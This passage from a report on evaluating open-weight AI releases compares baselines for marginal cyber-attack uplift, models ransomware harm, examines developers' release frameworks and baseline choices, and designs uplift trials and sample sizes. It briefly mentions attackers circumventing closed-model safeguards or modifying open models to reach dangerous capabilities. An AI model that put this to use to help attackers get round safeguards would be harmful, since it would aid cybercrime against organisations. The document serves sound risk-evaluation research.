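| Hired skilled attacker | 50 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 34.25% | 41.5% | 72.5 |

This calculation leaves out the earlier open model. If every attacker can also use that model and picks the option with the highest success rate, the 700 would already succeed 38% of the time. The release then adds 2 percentage points for them, or 14 successes. The 250 would stay with the closed model, because its success rate is 39%, so they still account for 2.5 extra successes. The total falls from 72.5 extra successes to 16.5.

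The 50 attackers who hire someone add nothing in either case. A release gives attackers another option without removing any, so someone who chooses well can ignore an option that is worse than what he has. His gain is

max(0, Y(new) − Y(b*))

where b* is his best feasible alternative. Multiplying the −30 points in the first table by 50 attackers would wrongly subtract 15 successes.

The totals change slightly if the 250 keep using the closed model and turn to an open model only when they lose access. Without the earlier open model, the new one would raise their success rate from 39% to 43%, for a total of 80 extra successes instead of 72.5. With the earlier model as a fallback, the new one would raise the rate from 42.2% to 43%, for a total of 16 instead of 16.5.

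These totals are also uncertain because the differences between models are small. If the researchers ran 100 attempts with each open model, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference would run from about −12 to 16 points. The 700 attackers could then have anywhere from zero to about 109 extra successes.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also treats attackers separately, but it measures marginal risk by how long withholding a model would delay each of them. Suppose the 1,000 attackers each make one attempt a month and another developer will release an equally good open model in three months. With the earlier open model available, withholding the new one would prevent 16.5 successes a month for three months, or about 50. The benefit of the delay also depends on how many defenders get to use the model first and what they do with it in that time.

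### If attackers choose badly or make more attempts

A release can add more successes among attackers who had overlooked a good existing option. Suppose the 700 kept using conventional tools even though the earlier open model was free to download, and publicity about the new model persuades them to switch. The release then adds 70 successes among them instead of 14. But 56 of the 70 would also have occurred if the publicity had been about the earlier model, so those 56 are weak evidence of what the new model can do.

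Poor choices after the release can reduce the total. If only half of the 700 manage to install the new model, their contribution in the first calculation falls from 70 to 35. If the 50 dismiss their hired attackers and make one attempt each with the new model, they lose 15 successes.

Those 50 might still have a good reason to switch. For $100, each could attack ten targets with the new model and expect four successes, compared with 0.7 from a single $2,000 attempt by a professional. Across all 50, that would be 165 extra successes. But if the earlier open model was available, each could already have expected 3.8 successes for the same $100, so the new release adds only 10 across the group.

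A model can also let attackers work faster. If a person using conventional tools makes one attempt a week and the new model lets him make three, his expected successes rise from 0.3 to 1.2 a week. For 700 such attackers, that is 630 extra successes a week, nine times the increase if everyone still made one attempt a week with the new model. If the earlier open model already allowed three attempts a week, the new one adds 42 successes a week.

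Many repeated attempts on the same target shrink the uplift in success rate. If attempts are independent, three tries raise the success rate to 66% with conventional tools and 78% with the new model, a difference of about 13 points. After ten tries, the rates are 97% and 99%, a difference of about 2 points, though the model may still save time.

### From successful attacks to harm

A successful attack on a hobbyist's website does far less damage than one on a hospital, so the number of extra successes isn't yet a measure of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the expected economic damage in a year for each of its nine attack scenarios. The calculation has four factors:

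annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

The paper's worked example is a ten-person criminal group that breaks into small and medium-sized companies through a public-facing application, then steals and encrypts their data. "Actor" here means the whole group.

| Factor | Central estimate without AI | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|
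| Number of groups | 10 | They started with about 700 ransomware affiliates (attackers who use other criminals' ransomware) and narrowed them by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | They weighed a group's working capacity (150), past attacks (350) and the income it would need (400) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | They multiplied the estimated success rates of nine steps, from initial access to encryption |
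| Harm per success | About $0.8 million | They added $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who do and don't pay, to $650,000 in recovery costs |

The product is about $102 million a year, but the inputs are very uncertain. The paper's range for the number of groups alone is 1 to 40.

If AI raised each of the four factors by 10%, annual harm would rise by 46%, because the factors multiply. An experiment that measures only the chance of success would capture just one of those increases.

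### The baseline and the expert estimates

The baseline is a world in which attackers either have no AI or get negligible benefit from it, but still have conventional tools. The ransomware group can use free exploit frameworks such as Metasploit, buy exploits and rent ransomware from other criminals. This is closest to the invented example's baseline of web search plus existing tools, although it also includes some hired help.

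To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if an AI system could solve particular benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a collection of real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. Simulations combined these estimates into a distribution of total harm, following the method in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

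The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Some thought AI would bring in new groups. Others argued that the hardest barrier for a ransomware affiliate isn't technical, and gave the example of the ransomware operation LockBit, which demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. This disagreement matters for an open release because a free model doesn't help a group that has the skills but can't raise the deposit or earn other criminals' trust.

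The nine experts estimated only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' success probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the increase in total harm could be less than a tenth of the human estimates.

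With the AI systems available in late 2025, estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages, so part of the decrease may come from the estimation method.

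All the estimates are highly uncertain. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, for example, the simulated experts' 5th-to-95th-percentile range for annual harm was about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, though they think the models can help compare risks.

### What this baseline can show about an open release

This baseline, like the no-AI control arm in RAND's trial, can show how much AI as a whole adds but not how much of that comes from one open release. Breaking the total into factors helps defenders see whether to prepare for more attackers, more attempts or more successful attacks.

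*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses "marginal risk" to mean the total increase in risk when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. It assumes that attackers can access all of a system's dangerous capabilities, either by circumventing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open model. An open and a closed model with the same benchmark results would therefore have the same estimated harm.

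The researchers suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because they thought determined attackers could already reach most capabilities, but it matters when comparing an open model with a closed one. As an invented example, suppose annual harm is $100 million without AI and $180 million if every attacker has full use of a certain closed model. If only 60% of attackers can get full use of it, harm is 100 + 0.6 × 80 = $148 million. An open model of equal ability that everyone can run would raise harm to $180 million, so its release adds $32 million. The same release would add $80 million against a no-AI baseline and nothing against a baseline that assumes every attacker has full use of the closed model.

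Researchers could apply the method to a real release by running it once with the models attackers can already use and again with the new model added. OpenAI used this kind of baseline to test gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, but it measured capabilities and did not try to reach a final judgement on risk.

Benchmarks with only a few reference tasks may be too coarse for the second run. The human experts made estimates for five tasks from each benchmark. If the new model is slightly better than its predecessor but the hardest reference task they can complete is the same, the method estimates the same level of harm for both, and the release appears to add no harm. Researchers would need reference tasks that distinguish the new model from the best one available, and new expert estimates for each.

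## Why studies have seldom compared every baseline

A study would have to test all five baselines on the same tasks to put them on one scale. The table shows how close the main studies came to doing this. "Measured" means the researchers had results for the baseline, "estimated" means they gave a figure based on judgement or outside data, and "asserted" means they stated a conclusion without testing it.

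| Study | Web search | Existing tools | Skilled attacker | Closed model | Earlier open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, Llama 3 | Measured | Asserted | Absent | Measured | Measured |
| Aguirre and colleagues, RAND trial | Measured, as "no AI" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sperisen and colleagues, RAND follow-up | Measured, as "no AI" | Asserted | Absent | Measured | Absent |
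| Fang and colleagues, one-day flaws | Absent | Measured | Estimated | Measured | Measured |
| ARTEMIS on a university network | Absent | Absent | Measured | Measured | Absent |
| *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gpt-oss on cyber tasks | Absent | Absent | Asserted | Measured | Absent |
| AISI, open models against closed | Absent | Absent | Estimated | Measured | Measured |

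Some entries credit a study with a baseline it did not fully test. RAND's follow-up had no control arm of its own and relied on people from the first trial, some of whom had used closed chatbots. Fang and colleagues estimated what an expert's time would cost but recruited no experts. Half of the participants in Meta's trial were experts, but the researchers used them to test what Llama 3 adds for an expert, not whether it can replace one.

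None of the seven studies measured more than three baselines. A search of the literature in October 2026 found no study that covered all five, even counting baselines that were only estimated or asserted. Companies may have run such comparisons without publishing them.

A study can also measure several baselines without making them comparable. Wan and colleagues compared people using Llama 3 with people using search engines on Hack The Box challenges, counting the attack phases they completed. They also compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 and Mixtral in a phishing simulation, scoring each model's persuasion in 250 test cases with another language model as the victim. Because the participants didn't attempt the Hack The Box challenges with GPT-4 Turbo, the results can't show how much of Llama 3's uplift over web search was already available from a rival model.

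### Reasons the researchers give

Most of the studies were designed to answer a narrower question than what a given release adds. Aguirre and colleagues wanted to know how much AI helps attackers below expert level, because AISI had commissioned RAND to fill that gap. An arm of hired professionals would have told them little about it. AISI's own comparison was meant to estimate defenders' preparation time, which did not require a search-engine baseline.

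Limited capacity also kept OpenAI from fine-tuning every rival of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on OpenAI's own biology tests, but omits both from a set of outside biology tests because they came out after that analysis was complete. The best existing open model can therefore change between the start of a study and its publication.

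Even government institutes have struggled to run a full comparison. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted, according to TechInformed. They based their overall estimate of its ability on ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain.

Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier research hard to reproduce, and that built-in safety measures can make some studies impossible. Someone who wants to add a missing arm a year later may find that the original model has been retired. Open models avoid this problem because a provider can't change or withdraw them, which AISI counts among their benefits.

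Few researchers can get a closed model without its safeguards. AISI has tested agents with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that these configurations are not commercially available. Developers have full access only to their own models. In the phishing simulation, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 built by Meta, but they mention no such version of GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo refused some requests, the simulation understated that model's abilities and made Llama 3 look stronger by comparison.

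The control group is also hard to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" as one way to keep AI out of a control group. A cutoff date is less suitable for cybersecurity, because it would also remove every exploit and write-up published since. A control participant attacking a flaw from 2026 would lose any public material about that flaw as well as access to AI.

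More realistic experiments also cost more. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but they admit that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A study with five baselines would therefore need equally skilled defenders in every arm.

Finally, results go out of date quickly. RAND's trial used the best models available in August 2025, and its results came out about nine months later, in late May 2026. AISI estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so open models about as capable as those in the trial may already have been available by then. A month later, RAND's follow-up with agents superseded the results. A larger trial with more arms would probably have taken longer and been even further out of date.

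*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes two remedies that practitioners have begun to use: standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure. If researchers preserved a trial's tasks and software, another team could add a missing baseline later without starting again. The new participants would still differ from the old ones, as they did in RAND's follow-up, but the tasks would be the same.

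### Reasons that have to be inferred

The studies don't give the following reasons for leaving baselines out, though each probably played a part.

People cost far more than model runs. Each professional in the ARTEMIS study received $2,000, which would cover about 43 runs of GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated company network at the prices AISI reported. A model can also repeat a task from a clean start, which a person can't. Researchers with a fixed budget will therefore tend to add another model before another group of people. This would explain why six of the seven studies include a closed model as a baseline and only one measured professionals directly.

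Most automated benchmarks have no human control, partly because developers need results within days each time they train a new model and can't recruit people that often. OpenAI had no human baseline for gpt-oss's cyber tests, but expected that a professional could solve all the cyber ranges and most of the CTFs. That expectation is reasonable, but it provides no time or cost to compare with the model's.

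Law and ethics largely explain why nobody has used criminals as the skilled attackers. A university can't pay a ransomware group to break into a company. Mirian and colleagues could hire account hackers because Google alone could consent for the service under attack. An attack on a whole corporate network would need consent from its owner, and probably from suppliers and hosting companies too, and few would want real criminals inside. Penetration testers are the practical substitute, although their prices and incentives differ.

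The comparisons also need different skills. A fair test of Metasploit needs someone who can configure it, a randomised trial needs someone who can recruit and manage participants, and a test of an adapted open model needs someone who can fine-tune it. Few teams have all three skills. Research groups may also get more credit for a new agent or benchmark than for rerunning an old one with a better control arm.

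A very large study can still have only one baseline. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the NeuroGrid results as possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind, with 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams registered. More than a quarter of the human-only teams and nearly a quarter of the AI teams never attempted a challenge. The contest compared people who used AI agents with people who didn't, so neither full participation nor more teams would have shown whether one model was better than another.

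### What release rules ask for

A developer deciding whether to release a model is likely to run the comparisons its own rules require. Different parts of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use different reference points.

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI's framework gives tools available in 2021 as an example. This baseline is a fixed set of conventional tools and excludes all frontier models, both open and closed.

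In biology, an individual model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help relative to "tools available in 2021". The cyber threshold has no date or named alternative. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The word "existing" is ambiguous, which matters for open releases. If an earlier open model has already removed a bottleneck, one could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists, so the next model can't remove it. Someone who measures bottlenecks against a world without AI would count both models.

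OpenAI considers rivals' models only when it judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Its safety advisers then look at the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and at public evidence of those models' safeguards. This excludes a rival model just below the threshold, even if many attackers use it.

OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

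That condition is much easier to meet with a closed model than with an open one. If a rival releases dangerous weights, OpenAI can offer a closed model of similar ability with monitoring and bans, and its safeguards will still be stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI also released weights, it would lose most of those controls and could hardly claim to be more protective. On this reading, the clause offers little support for the argument that one open release justifies another.

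Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way. OpenAI still used the existing version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to place Astra at the Critical cyber level. It reasoned that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This judgement concerns absolute capability, so a rival model with the same ability would not have changed it.

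OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with laws in California and the European Union. Its lowest cyber tier includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources". The tier description doesn't specify whether these resources include downloadable AI models. If they do, the baseline rises with each strong open release, so a model that would have counted as providing uplift last year may count as equivalent this year.

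OpenAI says its criteria, including "net new", draw partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The February 2025 version of that framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, a model can't uniquely enable something that attackers could already do with another available model, so the baseline can include models released by rivals.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, which the company has since revised, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost of high-impact attacks. The size of the reduction depends on the starting cost. If a hypothetical attack costs $100,000 with conventional tools and $15,000 with an existing AI model, a new model that lowers the cost to $8,000 meets the threshold when compared with conventional tools but falls far short when compared with the existing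 model.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on models with widely available weights. The agency compared the risks of these models with those of closed models and other existing technologies, and recommended that the government monitor the evidence before restricting open weights. The models it considered are now obsolete, but most of the dispute is still about those two comparisons.

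### Do developers choose favourable baselines?

A developer that picks its own baseline can pick one that makes its release look safe. Two of the studies in the table provide some evidence that this happens, though neither shows that the developer did it on purpose.

Wan and colleagues used different baselines in different tests. In the phishing simulation, human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 out of 5 and Llama 3 405B 2.62. A judge model also scored GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight Qwen 2 as significantly more successful than Llama. The researchers concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than alternatives already available to the public.

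On small programs with deliberate flaws, though, Llama 3 405B did better than every other model the researchers tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures), so a comparison with available models would have counted against the release. The researchers instead argued that no AI system had been shown to outperform conventional tools and manual methods on real software, although they hadn't run any conventional tools on the test programs. Their claim was defensible in 2024, when DFRLab had reached a similar view, and they did publish the unfavourable result. But someone who read only the conclusions would find a low risk in both cases and might not notice that the baseline had changed.

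The gpt-oss study has a different weakness. Its only baseline for cybersecurity was OpenAI's own o3, a stronger model, so a reassuring result was likely. OpenAI then judged the marginal risk of the release to be small, partly because of how gpt-oss compared with existing open models, but it had made that comparison only in biology.

OpenAI could have compared gpt-oss with o3 out of convenience as easily as self-interest, since it already had o3 and its scores. Two other details count against self-interest. The study placed gpt-oss below the High level, so OpenAI's own rules didn't require a comparison with rivals' deployments, but the study included one in biology anyway. OpenAI also adapted gpt-oss but not the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them.

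Developers of closed models have the opposite incentive. Anthropic gains commercially if open models look dangerous. It chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which few attackers could use, and with the safeguards on its own Claude models. Those comparisons help show how quickly open models are catching up, but they don't measure how much GLM-5.3 added over Kimi K3, which is most relevant to an attacker who already used open models.

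The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how selectively people could quote even one set of results. The leading closed US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder. Someone defending the release could point out that Kimi K3 scored 44 points lower than those models, while someone opposing it could point out that Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2. AISI and CAISI published both comparisons, which makes it much harder for either side to mislead readers.

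### The case for differential harm

The main reply to the charge is that a release decision should depend on differential harm, the change a release makes relative to what already exists. Withholding a model can prevent only attacks that would not happen without it. This is also the argument for a rolling baseline. OpenAI relied on differential harm for gpt-oss because it could do little to intervene once the weights were public.

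The reply is right in principle, but it only justifies comparing a release with the best option its likely attackers could actually use. It doesn't justify choosing a stronger model that they can't reach, or leaving out the earlier open models that they can. A developer relying on differential harm therefore has more reason than anyone to test those earlier models.

The developer's inability to intervene after release is a reason to ask what the release changes, as OpenAI did, but also to demand stronger evidence beforehand, because the developer can't correct a mistaken estimate later.

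A small marginal risk also doesn't settle whether to release a model, because the release may still be a bad idea if it brings little benefit. A larger risk may be worth accepting if defenders gain a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework for marginal risk has no way to weigh risks against the benefits of openness, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

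### Applying the same test to critics

Critics who compare an open release only with having no AI make the same kind of mistake. They attribute all the help AI can give an attacker to that release.

The agent in RAND's follow-up ran on closed models that were already on sale to the public. Its success therefore raises the baseline for releasing the weights of an equally capable model and, other things being equal, lowers the marginal risk of the release. The finding could easily be misused as a reason to keep those weights private. A critic of the release would have to show that it adds something else, such as freedom from monitoring and bans, or a much lower price. Both differences are plausible, but the follow-up did not measure either.

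Sperisen and colleagues did not make this argument. They asked how widely available offensive skills had become, and a comparison with people who lacked AI agents suits that question. A no-AI baseline also suits critics of AI development as a whole, or of a long series of releases whose small steps add up.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to supply the missing comparison. Kapoor and colleagues held that an incomplete study can't, on its own, show that marginal risk has increased. By the same reasoning, it can't show that marginal risk is low. This limit also applies to their own verdict on automated vulnerability detection, which relied partly on a lack of known misuse. People who think open weights should be available unless someone proves harm will treat a gap in the evidence as a reason to release, while those who give more weight to the fact that a release can't be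 undone will treat it as a reason to wait.

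## Designing a study with several baselines

One team could make most of the missing comparisons in a single study. The order of its decisions matters because the choice of attacker determines the baseline, which determines how many participants the study needs.

Take a developer that wants to know how much its new open-weight model would help novices with no budget break into a web application through a known flaw. The team would take these steps:

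1. Fix the attacker, the stage of the attack and one primary outcome. Here the outcome is whether a novice breaks into a test machine within eight hours.
2. Choose the primary baseline, which is this attacker's best feasible alternative. For the novice, it is probably web search, free attack tools and the best free model already available.
3. Add secondary baselines and write down what decision each one informs. If no result from a baseline would change a decision, leave it out.
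4. Equalise the conditions in every arm, except where the study varies one on purpose.
5. Run a pilot and use its success rates to set the sample size.
6. Preregister the plan, which means lodging it with a public registry before collecting data. Then run the study and report every comparison in the plan.

One of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is that researchers should write down in advance how they expect the AI to help and how that help might fail. For example, a team that expects the model to help novices pick the right Metasploit module should record which modules the novices pick. The guidelines draw on established practice in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves AI studies.

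Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed standard control conditions for common settings. In cybersecurity, such a standard could specify the scanner, its version and settings, the exploit database and one earlier open model. Two studies comparing a model with "existing tools" would then use the same tools.

A study of all five baselines needs seven arms, one for each baseline and two for the tested model. Participants in one tested-model arm have attack tools such as Metasploit, while those in the other have web search but no attack tools. The second arm is needed because comparing people who have the model and Metasploit with people who have only web search would measure the combined effect of the model and Metasploit.

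The team can't randomly assign a novice to be a professional attacker, so it has to recruit the professionals separately, and comparisons with that arm aren't randomised. Randomly choosing which test machines each person attacks at least prevents the professionals from getting easier ones.

### What to keep equal

| Condition | Usual rule | When to vary it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same limit in every arm, including time spent installing software | To see whether the uplift shrinks when attackers have longer |
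| Money | The same budget for each participant | To compare attackers with different means |
| Training | The same course for everyone, before assignment | To compare beginners with practised users |
| Attack tools | The same tools, versions and settings | To test whether the model replaces the tools |
| Web access | The same sites and the same rules on AI summaries and published exploits | To compare flaws with and without public exploit code |
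| Number of attempts | The same number, each on a freshly restored machine | To study attackers who can retry cheaply |
| Effort spent getting the best from each model | The same engineering hours and computing budget | To compare attackers who can adapt a model with those who can't |

Giving models different numbers of attempts can make one look much better than another when they perform equally well. If two models each succeed in 20% of independent attempts, one that gets five attempts will succeed at least once 67% of the time. Comparing that with a single attempt by the other model gives an apparent uplift of 47 percentage points.

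Models can differ so much in price that the same budget allows far more attempts with one than with another. At the prices AISI reported, the $12.50 that paid for one solved task with Claude Opus 4.5 would have paid for about 45 solved tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The team should fix the number of attempts if it wants to compare the models' abilities, and the budget if it wants to know what an attacker with little money could achieve.

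If only the model arm gets a lesson in writing prompts, the measured uplift includes the effect of the lesson. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants the same four-hour course on using language models before assigning them to an arm. A cyber trial could do the same and add a lesson on Metasploit, but the participants would then be less typical of complete beginners.

Effort is the hardest condition to equalise across models, since researchers usually know their own model best. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used during the attack, without levelling off. If every tenfold increase in computing added four completed steps (an invented figure), a new model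 given ten times the budget of an equally capable older one would appear to be four steps better. Running both models at several budgets shows whether one is ahead at all of them.

The tested model should also stay the same throughout the trial. Hong and colleagues gave their AI arm GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, as each came out. That resembles real life, but the trial therefore measured access to a changing set of models. A team testing an open-weight model can avoid this by using the same weights throughout.

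### A precedent from biology

Zhang and colleagues used more groups than most uplift studies. They compared novices with internet access, novices who also had AI models, models alone, and experts who had internet access but no models. The difference between the first two groups is the uplift. Comparing the assisted novices with the models alone shows whether the person adds anything, and comparing them with the experts shows how much the uplift matters in practice.

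Ten of the 57 novices switched between working with and without models from task to task, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47, who did coding and other long tasks, stayed in one condition. Expert scores were available for only four of the eight sets of tasks.

The groups worked under very different conditions, which may explain some of the differences between their results. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On the shorter question sets, the models answered from a single prompt, while the novices could work through the problem interactively. On one long virology task, participants received a key research paper that the models had to find, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

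A cyber team could use the same four groups but give the experts the same eight hours as the novices and let the models work as agents for the same time. The team can't reuse the biology results, because answering questions about viruses is a different task from breaking into a computer.

### The two-by-two design

The four-group design described earlier can show whether a new open model replaces the attack tools or makes them more useful. Suppose three of the groups have the success rates below, and consider two possible results for the group with both. (These figures are invented.)

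| | Without the open model | With the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Without attack tools | 20% | 38% |
| With attack tools | 30% | 40% or 60% |

On their own, the tools add 10 percentage points and the model adds 18. If the two gains simply added up, people with both would succeed 48% of the time.

In a hypothetical study, participants succeed 38% of the time with the model alone and 30% with the tools alone. If participants with both succeed 40% of the time, the tools add only 2 percentage points for someone who has the model, so the model has largely replaced them. If participants with both succeed 60% of the time, the tools add 22 points for someone with the model, and the model adds 30 for someone with the tools, so each makes the other more useful.

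In the second case, the model adds 18 points for novices without tools and 30 points for novices with tools. The team should report both figures, not just the 24-point average across the two rows.

Whether the tools and the model appear to interact can also depend on the scale used. The tools alone multiply the success rate by 1.5, and the model alone multiplies it by 1.9. If those gains multiplied, people with both would succeed 57% of the time, so a result of 60% would show almost no interaction. Percentage points are the better scale for marginal risk because they give the number of extra successful attacks. The team should choose the scale before it sees the data.

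Very easy machines can make complements look like substitutes. If 90% of people succeed with the tools alone and 90% succeed with the model alone, having both can add at most 10 percentage points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed to test an interaction at about four times the sample needed for a simple effect. The interaction combines four uncertain success rates instead of two, so each group must be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups. By the formula in the next section, detecting the 12-point gap between 48% and 60% would take about 461 people per group, or 1,844 in all. Detecting the 30-point gain for people who already have the tools would take about 40 per group.

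### How many participants

Suppose 20% of novices break in under the baseline. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate under the baseline and p₂ is the success rate with the model. z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% level, allowing for differences in either direction. z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. It is 0.84 for 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much individual results vary.

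An 18-point uplift, the size of the estimate for novices on the easiest chain in RAND's trial, would raise the success rate from 20% to 38%:

n = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.2356) / 0.18² ≈ 96

A 5-point uplift, the estimate for technical participants, would raise it to 25%:

n = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The second number is so much larger because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting the 18-point uplift takes 192 people across two arms. Aguirre and colleagues' entire trial had only 157, and it also divided them between two skill levels.

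If a study compares the model with five baselines at the 5% significance level, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is somewhat lower here because the comparisons share the model arm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and tests each one at 1%, which keeps the overall probability at 5% or below. This raises z₁ to 2.58.

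| Uplift to detect | Comparisons | Significance level for each | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 1 | 5% | 96 | 192 in two arms |
| 5 points | 1 | 5% | About 1,090 | About 2,180 in two arms |
| 18 points | 5 | 1% | About 143 | 858 in six arms |
| 5 points | 5 | 1% | About 1,620 | About 9,700 in six arms |

The seventh arm described earlier would raise the total from 858 participants to 1,001. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Some had far fewer. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Anthropic trial from 2024 had 30 experts and three arms. With 10 people per arm and a 20% baseline, a trial could reliably detect only an increase of roughly 50 percentage points or more.

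These totals assume that people succeed 20% of the time under every baseline. This is unlikely to hold, and the error matters most when the baseline is the earlier open model. If novices succeed 36% of the time with the earlier model and 38% with the new one, detecting the difference takes about 9,100 people per arm, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. This comparison matters most for a release decision, but it may be too expensive to run with human participants.

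Overestimating the baseline can also leave a study with too few participants. To detect a doubling of the success rate, a team needs 79 people per arm if the baseline is 20%, but 432 if it is 5%. Hong and colleagues overestimated their baseline despite running pilot tests, and they think realistic estimates may require larger pilots. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, predicting that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, nearly twice the share that did.

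The team must also allow for dropouts. In the same trial, 25 of the 153 participants (about 16%) left early or missed too many sessions. If the same share dropped out of both arms of a cyber trial and the team counted them as failures, the expected success rates would fall from 20% and 38% to about 17% and 32%, and the team would need 123 people per arm instead of 96.

Recruiting participants with varied backgrounds makes the results apply to more attackers, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that a very varied group needs a much larger sample, which may not be feasible. A team with a limited budget should usually study one skill level properly.

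The team could recruit fewer people by making the tested-model arm twice the size of the others. Every comparison uses that arm, so the six-arm total would fall from 858 to about 707. The team could also test the baselines in a fixed order, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first result that isn't significant. That design needs 96 people per arm, or 576 in all. But if the earlier open model comes first and the tested model differs little from it, testing will probably stop before reaching the other baselines.

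*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the 96 to about 163. The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer, but if the team can't recruit the extra people, it also makes a real uplift easier to miss. Before an irreversible release, that could be the more serious mistake. Reporting the confidence interval matters more than the choice of threshold.

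### Ways to reduce the cost

In a crossover with random order, each person works under two conditions, so differences between people matter less. If a person's result in one session has a correlation of ρ with their result in the other, the total number of participants is roughly

192 × (1 − ρ) / 2

If each person's scores under two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, testing everyone under both takes 48 people instead of 192. Randomizing the order of the conditions avoids the main flaw in Meta's trial, but practice can still carry over into the next session. For example, a novice who has used Metasploit for a day is no longer a beginner in later sessions. With six conditions, each person also needs six equally difficult challenges and six days, and more people will drop out.

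Counting completed steps captures information that a yes-or-no outcome misses. Suppose an attack has 10 steps, the number completed has a standard deviation of 3, and the model adds 1.5 steps on average. Detecting this effect takes about 63 people per arm. But an attacker who completes nine steps and fails at the tenth may gain nothing. In RAND's trial, uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions, so a step count could show a clear gain even if no more attackers reached their goal. The team should also report completed attacks.

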